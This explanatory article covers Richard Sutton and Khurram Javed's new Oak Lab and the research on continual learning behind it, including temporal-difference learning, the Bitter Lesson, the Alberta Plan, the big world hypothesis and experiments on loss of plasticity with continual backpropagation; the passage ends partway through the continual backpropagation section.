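# Richard Sutton, Oak Lab and the attempt to build an AI that learns in real time on 20 watts

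## Sutton, Javed and the basics of learning machines

On Monday 13 July 2026, Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed announced that they were leaving Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start their own company, Oak Lab. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain more reward over time. Javed is his former doctoral student. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes their goal as an agent with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that learning changes) that learns and plans on 20 watts.

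### The two founders

Few universities offered a computer science degree when Sutton started college, so he studied psychology at Stanford and took computing courses on the side (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Richard Sutton*). In 1978 he went to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Andrew Barto supervised his doctorate, and in the 1980s they developed much of the mathematics and many of the basic algorithms of reinforcement learning. Their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, came out in 1998, with a second edition in 2018, and is still the standard one. The Association for Computing Machinery counted more than 75,000 citations of the book when it announced that Sutton and Barto had won the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing (ACM, 2025).

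Sutton moved to the University of Alberta in August 2003, after years in the research labs of the telephone companies GTE and AT&T. The field was in an "AI winter", with little money and few jobs. He later said he moved for the tenured post, for the people Alberta was hiring, and because he disliked American politics after the invasion of Iraq. He was also seriously ill with a melanoma that doctors had found in 1999, and the outlook was poor. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he recalled being in yet another remission and deciding that, since he hadn't died, he might as well get another job. At Alberta he founded a reinforcement learning lab. His doctoral students included David Silver, who later worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017.

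In 2017 DeepMind, the British AI lab owned by Google's parent Alphabet, chose Edmonton for its first research office outside the UK and put Sutton in charge with his Alberta colleagues Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. On 24 January 2023 DeepMind confirmed that it would close the office. It told Global News that the reason was cost, since Edmonton was the only foreign site it managed itself, while the others were inside Google's offices (*DeepMind confirms AI research office closing in Edmonton*, 2023). The researchers could relocate, but Sutton left, helped found a small non-profit called the Openmind Research Institute, and joined Keen the same year.

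Javed, who is much younger, took a degree in software engineering in Islamabad and came to Alberta in 2018 for a master's with Martha White, planning to go into industry afterwards. Then some of his work came up in a meeting Sutton was attending, and the two began to collaborate. Javed applied for a doctorate only about six months later, when they had made enough progress for a thesis proposal. In a CV from those years, he dates the start of the doctorate to September 2021. He studied how an agent can build its own running summary of its situation in real time.

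### Reward, value and temporal-difference learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that receives observations and a reward signal and chooses actions. The reward is a number, and the designer decides what produces it, such as a point scored in a game or a parcel delivered. Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads with some probability to a new state and a reward, and the aim is to maximize total reward in the long run. In the older theory of these processes, the probabilities and rewards are known. In reinforcement learning, as ACM points out, the agent may know neither and has to learn about them by acting.

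Learning from reward is hard because the reward often comes late. A bad chess move may lose the game thirty moves later, but the agent needs to judge the move now. The standard solution is a value function, which predicts the total future reward from each state, counting distant rewards for less than near ones. An agent with good predictions can act well by preferring actions that lead to high-value states, as long as it sometimes tries other actions in case the predictions are wrong.

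One way to get good predictions is to wait until the end, add up the reward and adjust. Temporal-difference learning, which ACM calls the foremost contribution of Barto and Sutton, doesn't wait. It corrects each prediction with the next prediction:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the predicted value of the current state, $s'$ is the next state, and $r$ is the reward received on the way there. The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The quantity in the brackets is the prediction error, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the prediction moves in response to it.

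A warehouse robot, for example, might receive one unit of reward per parcel delivered, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. At the loading bay it predicts a value of 15. One step later it has delivered two parcels and stands in a corridor for which it predicts 20. The reward plus the discounted new prediction comes to 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, which is 5 more than the robot had predicted. So it raises its prediction for the loading bay by a tenth of 5, to 15.5.

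Nobody gave the robot the right answer, and the second prediction may be wrong too. But the corrected estimate includes one step of actual reward, and the corridor's value will get its own correction a moment later. Over many trips, information about reward spreads back to the states that come before it.

The update needs only two neighbouring moments, and the agent can discard both afterwards. Streaming learning means learning from each moment of experience once, as it arrives, without storing it. *SwiftTD* (Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton, 2024) describes temporal-difference learning as the dominant way to learn predictions from a live stream of data. The idea came from psychology and is now used there too. Specific reinforcement learning algorithms now give the best explanation of many findings about the brain's dopamine system.

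### Weights, gradients and step sizes

The warehouse robot could keep its values in a table with one row per location. A table won't work for a robot with a camera, because it will almost never receive the same image twice. It needs a function that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, and most of AI now uses neural networks for this.

A neural network is a large formula made of small, similar pieces called units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. It then passes the sum through a simple function, very often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The units sit in layers. Pixels go into the first layer, and the answer, such as a predicted value, comes out of the last. The layers in between output features, which are quantities the agent computes from its experience and uses to describe its situation. The weights, which we can treat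 here as the same thing as parameters, start out random.

Training changes a network's weights to reduce its error. Suppose a toy network has a single weight, currently 2. For an input of 3 it outputs 6, but the right answer is 9. It misses by 3, and the square of the miss, the usual measure of error, is 9. The gradient is the rate at which this error changes as the weight changes. Here it is −18, and the minus sign means that raising the weight slightly would lower the error. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error, by the size of the gradient times the step size (also called the learning rate). With a step size of 0.01, the weight goes to 2.18 and the output to 6.54, which is closer to 9. With a step size of 0.2, the weight goes to 5.6 and the output to 16.8, which overshoots 9 by 7.8, a bigger miss than before. Engineers normally find a workable step size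 by experiment.

A real network has millions or billions of weights, and nudging each one separately to measure its effect would take far too long. Backpropagation finds all the gradients in one backward sweep. It starts from the miss at the output and uses the chain rule of calculus to work out, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed. Replacing the robot's table with a network, and the miss with the temporal-difference error, gives a simple form of deep reinforcement learning.

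Sutton had doubts about gradient descent as early as 1986. Mahmood (2025), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture on learning without stored data, quotes him as saying that year that the method tends to alter features that are already useful when it could be making new ones out of unused units. This is still a large part of Sutton's complaint forty years later.

### How a language model comes to have fixed weights

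ChatGPT and its rivals are also neural networks, and their developers make them in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network receives stretches of text, much of it from the internet, and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The lower the probability it gave the one that actually came next, the larger the error. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights, and the process repeats over trillions of words. Pre-training involves no rewards or actions, because the text supplies the right answer.

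Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and their preferences become a reward signal. More recent models also undergo extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the result. The systems Sutton criticises therefore already use methods from his field, and his disagreement is largely about what happens after this training.

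Training then stops. The developer copies the finished weights onto servers, and everyone's conversations use those same weights. The model can still use something it read a minute ago, because the conversation so far is part of its input, and a product can save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed acknowledges that more context changes the model's state, but says the weights don't change. He names two exceptions, both models from the code-editor company Cursor, whose weights do change with use. As far as he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and then makes one update from all of it. He finds this inefficient for a person who wants to teach their own copy of a model something specific.

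He and Sutton want run-time learning, also called continual learning, which means changing the weights while the system is in use as well as in any training phase beforehand. They don't object to pre-training as such.

### What goes wrong when a network keeps learning

Developers can keep running gradient descent after a model is released, but the results are usually bad. Researchers have known one of the reasons since the 1980s.

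In ordinary training, each update averages the gradients from a batch of examples, often hundreds or thousands, which the developer has shuffled beforehand. The quirks of single examples mostly cancel out, and each batch is much like the next. A system that learns while in use instead gets its examples one at a time, in the order things happen, with long runs of similar ones.

Under those conditions a network is prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge when it trains on something new. If the toy network has already learned that an input of 1 should give 2, its weight is 2. Learning that an input of 3 should give 9 raises the weight to 3, and now an input of 1 gives 3. The gradient for the new example contains no information about the old one. A large network can store both facts, but each weight helps store many facts, and gradient descent makes whatever change most quickly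 reduces the current error.

The classic remedy is replay, which means storing past experience and training on it again alongside new experience. Mahmood traces the idea to Hinton and Plaut, who used "rehearsing" in 1987 to restore a network's blurred old memories, and to McCloskey and Cohen's original 1989 paper on catastrophic forgetting. Lin brought replay into reinforcement learning in 1992 and found that it sped up learning, and deep reinforcement learning came to depend on it.

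Replay takes memory, since the agent has to keep its raw experience, and it takes time. The delay is easy to miss in a simulation, where the world pauses while the agent trains, but the world around a physical robot doesn't pause. Mahmood compares the time for a batch update with a robot's action cycle of 40 milliseconds and concludes that such updates are too slow for learning in real time, because the robot misses the deadline for its next action. When his group shrank the store of past experience, performance collapsed. Older reinforcement learning algorithms didn't need replay or batch updates, but they mostly used simple linear functions on top of features that someone had fixed in advance. His group didn't get deep networks to learn well from a stream without replay until 2024.

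In 2019 Javed and White took another approach to reducing forgetting, using the interference between old and new learning as a training signal. The networks developed sparse features, meaning that only a few are active for any given input, and forgot less as learning continued. That makes sense, because an update then disturbs only a small part of the network.

Loss of plasticity is a separate, slower problem in which a network loses its ability to learn anything new, whether or not it keeps its old knowledge. Mahmood lists several causes, and the dormant unit is probably the easiest to picture. A unit that outputs zero for negative sums can drift until its sum is negative for every input it receives. It then always outputs zero, the gradients of its incoming weights are zero, and gradient descent on those weights cannot make it active again. Weights can also grow so large that ordinary training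 steps barely change what the network does. Sutton's explanation, in the Sequoia Capital interview, is that a network has random weights only at the start, and training gradually uses up the variety they provide.

Researchers call this pair of problems the stability-plasticity dilemma, because a simple fix for either one makes the other worse. Very small step sizes protect old knowledge but leave the network hardly able to learn, while large ones let it learn but put old knowledge at risk. A language model with fixed weights is at one extreme. While people are using it, it can't forget anything stored in its weights or add anything to them.

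## The case for learning at run time, 2019 to 2024

Sutton set out his case against fixed weights in work published between 2019 and 2024, though parts of it are much older. The first piece is an essay that doesn't mention fixed weights.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". He attributed this to the exponential fall in the cost of computing. Researchers mostly work as if their computing power will stay the same, he argued, so the obvious way to improve a program is to put more of their own knowledge into it. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computing power becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes the one built on human knowledge.

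His first example is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, looking ahead through huge numbers of possible moves and replies. Researchers who had spent years building human understanding of chess into their programs dismissed this as brute force and pointed out that people don't play that way. The same pattern followed in Go twenty years later, though the winning programs also learned a value function by playing against themselves.

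In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more computation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or for shapes like cylinders, but neural networks have replaced them.

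Sutton names two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. He also argues that the contents of a mind, such as its ideas about space or objects, are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods for finding such ideas. He wants agents that can discover things, rather than agents that contain "what we have discovered".

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton says you do need fancy algorithms, as long as they scale with computation, and rejects some people's reading of the essay as saying that clever algorithms don't matter. He also grants in the essay that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term and in principle needn't conflict with learning. His complaint is that in practice the two compete for researchers' time, and researchers get attached to their own approach.

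The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson*, within a week (Brooks 2019). Sutton's vision example is probably the easiest to attack. He says modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but convolution is itself human knowledge. It builds in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another corner of the picture. So Sutton's examples support building in less human knowledge, but they don't show how little is enough.

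Language models became dominant after the essay, and Sutton now calls them both a positive and a negative example of its lesson. They are a positive example because training on the internet's text let developers use enormous amounts of computation. He expects them to become a negative one because people wrote that text, there is only so much of it, and the world is far bigger than anything stored there. He doesn't think artificially generated training data solves this. He words this forecast cautiously, and models have kept improving since he made it. Some of that improvement comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, which is closer to what the essay recommends than imitating human text is.

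I'm wary of reading Sutton's present view into his 2019 essay. It counts speech recognition with "huge training sets" among the successes of learning, and people produced those recordings. It also leaves open when learning should happen, so a network that learns for months in a data centre and then stops for good is consistent with it.

### The Alberta Plan

Three years later, Sutton took a position on that question with the two colleagues who ran DeepMind's Edmonton office with him. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) set out a programme for the next five to ten years. In a talk that summer, covered by the Edmonton research institute Amii in *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), Sutton called the plan "a direct run" at understanding intelligence.

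The plan limits the agent to learning from its ordinary experience, meaning the observations it receives, the actions it takes and the reward. The agent gets no special training sets, human help or access to the inner workings of its environment. The plan takes a stricter position than the 2019 essay by listing human-labelled training sets, along with human insight, as things that don't scale with computing power.

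The most important constraint for run-time learning is temporal uniformity, which means that the agent's algorithms treat every moment the same way. If the agent learns at all, it learns at every time step, so there is no separate training period. The same applies to planning and making new features. Taken strictly, this rules out the separate pre-training phase that Javed now says he is happy with. But the three authors present it partly as a self-imposed discipline that leaves fewer designs to consider, and they accept that there may be good reasons to break it.

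Computation is also limited, and the world keeps changing while the agent computes. A short time step lets the agent react quickly but may not leave enough time to find the best action. The plan therefore has the agent react at every step while planning continues in the background. The agent can also take a harmless action to allow more time for planning, as a chess player waits until she is sure of her move. Finally, the environment may contain other agents, which can change their behaviour in response to what this one does.

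The twelve steps fall into groups:

| Steps | What the researchers have to work out |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Continual learning when the right answers are supplied, first with fixed features and then with features the system finds itself |
| 3–4 | The same for predictions about a live stream of experience, and then for choosing actions |
| 5–6 | Learning to maximize average reward per step, for tasks that never end |
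| 7–9 | Planning with a learned transition model (predictions of the next state and reward), including a first complete prototype |
| 10–11 | Planning with options, which are extended ways of behaving, and replacing the ones that prove useless; step 11 is called Oak |
| 12 | An agent that improves the decisions of a person or another agent |

Step one is deliberately simple. The learner is a single weighted sum of its inputs, and the correct weights drift slowly over time. It has to set a separate step size for each weight without an expert's help. Relevant features should get large step sizes and irrelevant ones small step sizes, so the step sizes are already an estimate of which features are useful.

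In step two, the system also has to create new features by combining existing ones. It can keep only a limited number, so it needs a way to decide which old feature to drop, what to replace it with, and how long to test the replacement before judging it. The plan's title for this step is "Supervised feature finding". Sutton now describes it as continual deep learning, and in the interview with Sequoia Capital he called it "almost the most important" step because it makes everything else possible.

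Steps three and four repeat the earlier steps in harder settings, and the transition model in the later steps also has to keep learning as the world changes. If a network with many layers can't keep learning even when someone supplies the right answers, it is unlikely to do so with a delayed reward. However, Sutton thinks the second half of the plan, on finding the right abstractions, may matter as much.

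Sutton's non-profit, the Openmind Research Institute, adopted the plan as its programme (Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023)). Progress on the first items in the plan has been slow. In 2026, four years in, Sutton was still hoping to get continual deep learning working well "in the next couple years".

### The big world hypothesis

The plan assumes that an agent should go on learning for as long as it exists. The argument for this is the big world hypothesis, which Javed presented at a University of Alberta seminar in March 2023 (Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023)) and published with Sutton as a short paper in 2024. Sutton says the idea had been floating around Alberta for five or ten years before that. It goes roughly like this:

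1. The world contains many other agents, some of them as complex as this one, along with everything else. So it is far more complex than any single agent.
2. The agent therefore can't hold the right prediction or the best action for every situation. More data won't fix this, because the limit is on what the agent can represent.
3. Its knowledge has to be approximate, and severely so.
4. An approximation can be good in one part of the world at the expense of others, and at any given time the agent is only in one part.
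5. So the agent does best if it fits its approximation to the part it is in and refits it when it moves on. It never finishes learning.

Researchers call this kind of continual refitting tracking. The alternative is converging, where the agent settles on one solution and keeps it.

Javed's version covers only "many problems". Noughts and crosses is an exception, because it is small enough for an agent to learn the best move in every position and then stop learning. Step four also assumes, though the list doesn't state it, that the agent stays in one part of the world long enough for the refitting to help. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, a master's thesis that Sutton supervised, calls this temporal coherence, the tendency of experience to be consistent over short periods. For example, the temperature of a room will be about the same a second from now.

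### A robot that can store one number

Suppose the warehouse robot has to predict its braking distance. It always stops in 10 centimetres in the main hall and in 20 centimetres on the icy floor of the cold store. It brakes 20 times in one room, then 20 times in the other, and so on forever. It can't tell which room it is in, and it can store only one number, its prediction.

The best fixed prediction is 15. It misses by 5 every time, for a squared error of 25.

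Now suppose the robot adjusts its number after every stop, moving it halfway to the distance it just measured (a step size of 0.5). When it enters the cold store, its prediction is very close to 10, so it misses by about 10. The next misses are about 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. Over the 20 stops the squared errors add up to about 133, an average of 6.7. The average for the best possible fixed robot is almost four times as high, even though the adjusting robot's predictions are very inaccurate just after each doorway.

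The advantage depends on the robot staying in the same room for a while. If it went through the doorway after every stop, the adjusting robot's prediction would always be closer to the correct value for the room it had just left. Its average squared error would then be 44, compared with 25 for the fixed prediction.

Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) argued in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that tracking, or continuing to adapt to recent experience, can be worthwhile even when the world stays the same. Many people in machine learning had thought it was useful only when the world changes. They built a simple prediction task, the Black and White problem, in which the rules stay fixed and tracking still beats any algorithm that converges. They found the same in computer Go, where the rules never change but the positions in one game resemble each other much more than they resemble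 Go positions in general. Koop reports that memory which adapted to recent experience improved dramatically on the best static solution, both in Go and in a simple prediction task.

Their third result concerns the step size. The robot's average squared error is 6.7 with a step size of 0.5, about 21 with 0.1, and slightly over 25 with 0.01, so adjusting is pointless at the smallest step size. A poor step size mostly slows a converging agent at the start, but it harms a tracking agent's performance for as long as the agent runs. Sutton and his two co-authors used IDBD, an algorithm Sutton had published in 1992, to learn a separate step size for each weight. This made a dramatic long-term difference on the Black and White problem but only a small one on a comparable problem where the learner could converge.

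### Whether larger models close the gap

If the robot could store a second number and had a sensor to detect which room it was in, it would no longer need tracking. It could store 10 for the hall and 20 for the cold store, and it would never miss or need to learn again. Language models have grown enormously, so perhaps they too will no longer need to keep learning.

*The Big World Hypothesis* answers this, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises it, by arguing that more computing also makes the other agents in the world more complex, and any model of the world then has to cover them too. When the robot gets a bigger network, the fifty other robots it has to avoid get bigger networks as well.

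Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, put the question in mathematical form. They define an agent's capacity $c$ as the amount of information about its past that it can retain, and $\mathcal{L}(c)$ as the lowest average prediction error that any agent of that capacity can achieve. A world is $k$-complex if

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \Theta\left(\frac{1}{c^{k}}\right)$$

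which means that the error falls in proportion to a fixed power of capacity. If $k$ is 1, ten times the capacity gives a tenth of the error. If $k$ is 0.1, it removes only about a fifth. The error keeps shrinking in both cases but never reaches zero. In the usual test problems for continual learning, by contrast, a big enough agent soon has almost nothing left to gain.

They took the idea from language models, whose error falls roughly as a power of the computing spent on them. They also tested it on Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that follows a very simple update rule but can run any computer program. Deeper networks predicted the cells better, and the improvement approximately followed a power law. They propose $k$-complexity as a requirement for artificial test worlds, and didn't measure it in the real world.

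If the world is like this, growth shrinks the gap without closing it. I think the more serious question is whether the remaining gap matters. A robot can avoid hitting the other fifty robots without predicting everything going on inside them. The second step of the argument follows only if the part of the world that affects the agent's reward is also too big to represent, and the presence of other agents doesn't establish that.

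*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the rival "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), the idea that neural networks converge on a shared picture of reality as they improve. If that idea is right, an agent could train in a learned simulator that closely approximates the world's rules, then work in the real world without further learning. Under the big world hypothesis, no simulator will cover everything, so the agent has to choose what to remember and what to forget.

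*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) also addresses size. It includes a theorem that if computing time doesn't matter, brute-force computation can give optimal answers without any learning, by working everything out from scratch each time. This fits Sutton and Javed's argument reasonably well, because their argument is about agents that have limited computing power and must act now.

### Proofs about agents inside their world

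Some later work tries to derive the size difference between agent and world from first principles, without assuming a limit on the agent. It starts from the idea that an agent is part of its world, whereas standard theory usually treats the two as separate. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that AIXI, a well-known mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, has to be larger than its environment and isn't computable.

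*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) places the agent inside the world. It illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. The grid can run any program, so a finite patch of it could in principle be a learning agent. However large the patch is, the grid around it is larger, and there are always behaviours that the agent can't produce. This establishes the first premise for agents of any size, at least in an infinite world.

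They then prove that a certain kind of agent should never stop learning. The agent tries to maximize what they call interactivity:

$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour. The program gets no input in the first term and the agent's past as input in the second. Interactivity is high when the future is complicated but the past makes it predictable. No one can compute $K$ in general, so in practice interactivity is measured as the error of a frozen predictor minus the error of one that keeps learning.

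With that measure, an agent that stops learning scores zero, because the two predictors become identical. The theorem is correct but nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show that an agent pursuing an ordinary reward has to keep learning. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and adaptability as speculative.

In the experiment, agents received a stream consisting only of their own actions, so each had to keep producing behaviour that was new but learnable. Deep networks with nonlinear units, the kind nearly everyone uses, soon failed, and their actions had no predictable structure. Deep networks with purely linear units kept going, producing a slowly changing wave, and did better as they got deeper.

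### Whether the weights have to change

A robot with the fixed rule "predict whatever the last braking distance was" does better than the one-number robot, which should worry Sutton and Javed. It misses by 10 at each doorway and is then exactly right until the next one, so its average squared error is 5, compared with 6.7 for the robot that adjusts its number by half. Its rule never changes, and it adapts only by remembering the last stop.

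A language model with fixed weights is a much more elaborate version of this, with its weights as the rule and the conversation so far as the memory.

The formal work treats changes to weights and changes to context alike. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent by its state, which it updates from each new observation and which could be weights, a stored conversation or both. They split the agent's error into forgetting, which is losing useful information it once had, and implasticity, which is failing to take in useful information from a new observation. If new observations always contain information that would improve the agent's predictions, an agent whose state stops changing must suffer from implasticity. A model whose context keeps changing still has a changing state in this sense, even if its weights are fixed.

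They also describe an exception, a world in which every part of the past is equally informative about the future. In that world, an agent with a full memory gains nothing by replacing an old fact with a new one, so the best agent might as well stop learning. They consider such worlds unrealistic, so they exclude them from their proposed tests.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton replies that training a language model's weights involved creating and organising many new concepts, and that he wants this process to continue after release. Javed argues that context isn't enough, using the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. At first they can't walk, because everything they know about walking depends on that sense. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

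If the robot's route changed so that it switched rooms after every stop, the rule "same as last time" would miss by 10 every time. That is a squared error of 100, far worse than never adapting. A robot that could change the rule itself would learn to predict 30 minus the last distance and would then make no more errors on this route.

A language model would probably spot this pattern from a few examples in its context, since it has seen many alternating sequences in training. So the disagreement is about how unfamiliar a change can be before a model with fixed weights can't respond usefully. The big world hypothesis implies that some such changes will always exist, but it does not predict how often an agent will meet them or how much they will hurt its performance.

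## Experiments on networks that stop learning, 2021 to 2024

Changing a model's weights during use will help only if the network can still learn by then. Sutton's group at the University of Alberta tested ordinary deep networks and found that they gradually stop learning. A first version of the work came out in 2021. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, reported the full results.

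Psychologists had seen the effect around 2000, in small networks that modelled how people process words learned early or late in life. Demonstrating it properly takes a lot of computation, because the network has to train for a very long time and researchers have to repeat the run with many settings to rule out a bad choice of step size. The Alberta group estimated that this took a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation as training one network. They therefore used fairly small networks and older test problems, and considered a systematic study of large language models unaffordable.

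### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Dohare and colleagues took 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and made a long series of tasks from them, each with just two categories, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times, and then the researchers tested it on 200 new ones. It kept its weights for the next pair, except those leading into the two output units, which the researchers reset to zero. The tasks don't get harder over time, so a falling score means the network is getting worse at learning.

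The baseline was a linear network, which has no hidden layers and only computes weighted sums of the pixels. Its output weights are its only weights, so resetting them for each task restarts the whole network, and its average score doesn't fall.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the clearest figures. The deep network got 89% right on an early task and 77% on the 2,000th, so its error rate roughly doubled. The linear network also scored about 77%, so by the end the deep network's extra layers gave it almost no advantage.

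Changing the step size didn't prevent this. With a step size of 0.01, the network did best on the first two tasks and eventually fell below the linear baseline. With smaller step sizes, it improved for a while, then declined until it was only slightly better than the baseline. The results are averages over 30 runs, and one member of the group independently reproduced the experiment to check whether a bug had caused the decline.

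### A growing set of categories

CIFAR-100 is a set of small pictures in 100 categories. In this experiment, a more modern network with 18 layers started with five categories and received five more at each stage. It trained on the old pictures along with the new ones, and had to tell apart all the categories it had received so far.

This task gets harder, so even a network that could still learn well would lose accuracy. The researchers therefore compared the original network at each stage with an identical one trained from random weights on the same pictures. Up to 40 categories, the original network was more accurate than the new one, presumably because it could reuse features. Then it fell behind, and with all 100 categories its accuracy was 5% lower.

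That's a much smaller loss than in the ImageNet sequence, though the network had several standard aids to training, including a mild penalty on large weights. The early advantage matters in practice because developers who pre-train a model and then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) go through only a few stages. Dohare and colleagues don't expect their remedy to help much in such cases.

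### A robot that forgets how to walk

For reinforcement learning, the group used a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints. The robot was rewarded for moving forwards and penalised for large actions and hard contact with the ground. Every 2 million time steps, the researchers changed the floor's friction within a hundredfold range, so the robot had to adjust its walk.

The agent learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. The agent did well until the friction first changed, then did worse and worse.

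With constant friction, PPO's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. Researchers usually stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, so they would miss the collapse. A reinforcement learning agent's experience changes whenever its behaviour does, even if its environment stays the same, as it did here.

The group compared several versions of PPO in this test and didn't include a linear learner. A freshly initialised network wouldn't be a useful comparison, because PPO stores little past experience and a fresh agent would have to learn to walk from nothing.

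Some of the failure came from Adam, the optimizer PPO normally uses to set the size of each weight change. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and makes smaller changes where the squares have been large. With the default settings, the average of the squares reacts much more slowly than the average of the gradient, so a sudden large gradient can produce a very large weight change before Adam compensates. Making both averages react at the same speed helped a lot, but performance still declined after the first two changes in friction.

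### What changes inside the networks

The learning algorithm stays the same from the first task to the last and only the weights change, so the small random weights at the start must have some useful property that training destroys. To look for it, Dohare and colleagues used a problem that needed less computation, with 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. For each new task they chose a new random rearrangement of the pixels and applied it to every picture. The network saw each picture once per task and got no signal when the task changed. As its accuracy fell over 800 tasks, three other things happened.

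Some units went dormant, or died. With a step size of 0.01, up to a quarter of the units were dead by the end. Because pixel values in this problem are never negative, dead units in the first layer cannot recover.

The weights also grew. Large weights tend to make the error very sensitive to some changes in the network and barely sensitive to others, so no single step size works well for all of them.

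Finally, the features became less varied. The researchers measured this with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent features a layer has:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Each $p_k$ is the share of the layer's total activity that lies along one independent direction (technically, a singular value divided by the sum of the singular values). A layer with four equally strong directions has shares of 0.25 each and an effective rank of 4. If one direction has a share of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the effective rank is about 1.2. The layer still has four units, but they nearly duplicate each other, so the network has few distinct features to use when learning the next task.

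These are correlations, and they don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse without noticeably worsening any of the three measures.

### Continual backpropagation

The group's remedy is to keep supplying what the network had at the start. Continual backpropagation is ordinary backpropagation plus a routine that replaces a few little-used units with new random ones. After each weight update, it goes through the following steps in every hidden layer:

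1. Add one to the age of each unit.
2. Update each unit's utility, a score for how much it contributes to the next layer.
3. Count the mature units, those older than a set threshold. Multiply their number by the replacement rate $\rho$ and add the result to a running counter.
4. If the counter has passed 1, find the mature unit with the lowest utility. Give it new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights to zero, reset its age and utility to zero, and subtract 1 from the counter.

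The utility is a running average:

$$u \leftarrow \eta\,u + (1-\eta)\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's current output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. The researchers set $\eta$ to 0.99, so each new example counts for 1% of the score. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small.

The counter is needed because the replacement rate works out to less than one unit per update. In the CIFAR-100 test, the rate was 0.00001 and the last hidden layer had 512 units, which gives 0.00512 units per update, or one replacement about every 200 updates.

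Suppose a small layer has three units, the maturity threshold is 100 updates, and the counter has just passed 1.

| Unit | Age | Output | Outgoing weights | Old utility | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 and −0.3 | 1.5 | 1.501 |
| B | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0498 |
| C | 40 | 0.5 | 0.01 and 0 | 0.001 | 0.00104 |

Unit B's score, for example, is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.0498. C has the lowest score but is too young to be replaced, so the algorithm replaces B. Without this protection, the algorithm would keep deleting its newest units, since every new unit starts with a utility of zero.

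The next layer loses very little, because B was adding only 0.02 and 0.01 to its units. The new B's outgoing weights start at zero, so at first it doesn't affect what the network already does.

B can still learn when its outgoing weights are zero. Suppose its random incoming weights are 0.1 and −0.05 and the next example gives it inputs of 8 and 4. Its output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the error would fall at a rate of 2 as the input to a unit in the next layer rose, the gradient for B's outgoing weight to that unit is 0.6 × −2 = −1.2. A step size of 0.01 moves the weight from 0 to 0.012. B's incoming weights don't change on this update because their gradients are multiplied by the outgoing weights, which were zero. They can change from the next update on. If B turns out to be useful, its outgoing weights and utility will grow. If not, the algorithm may replace B again once it is mature.

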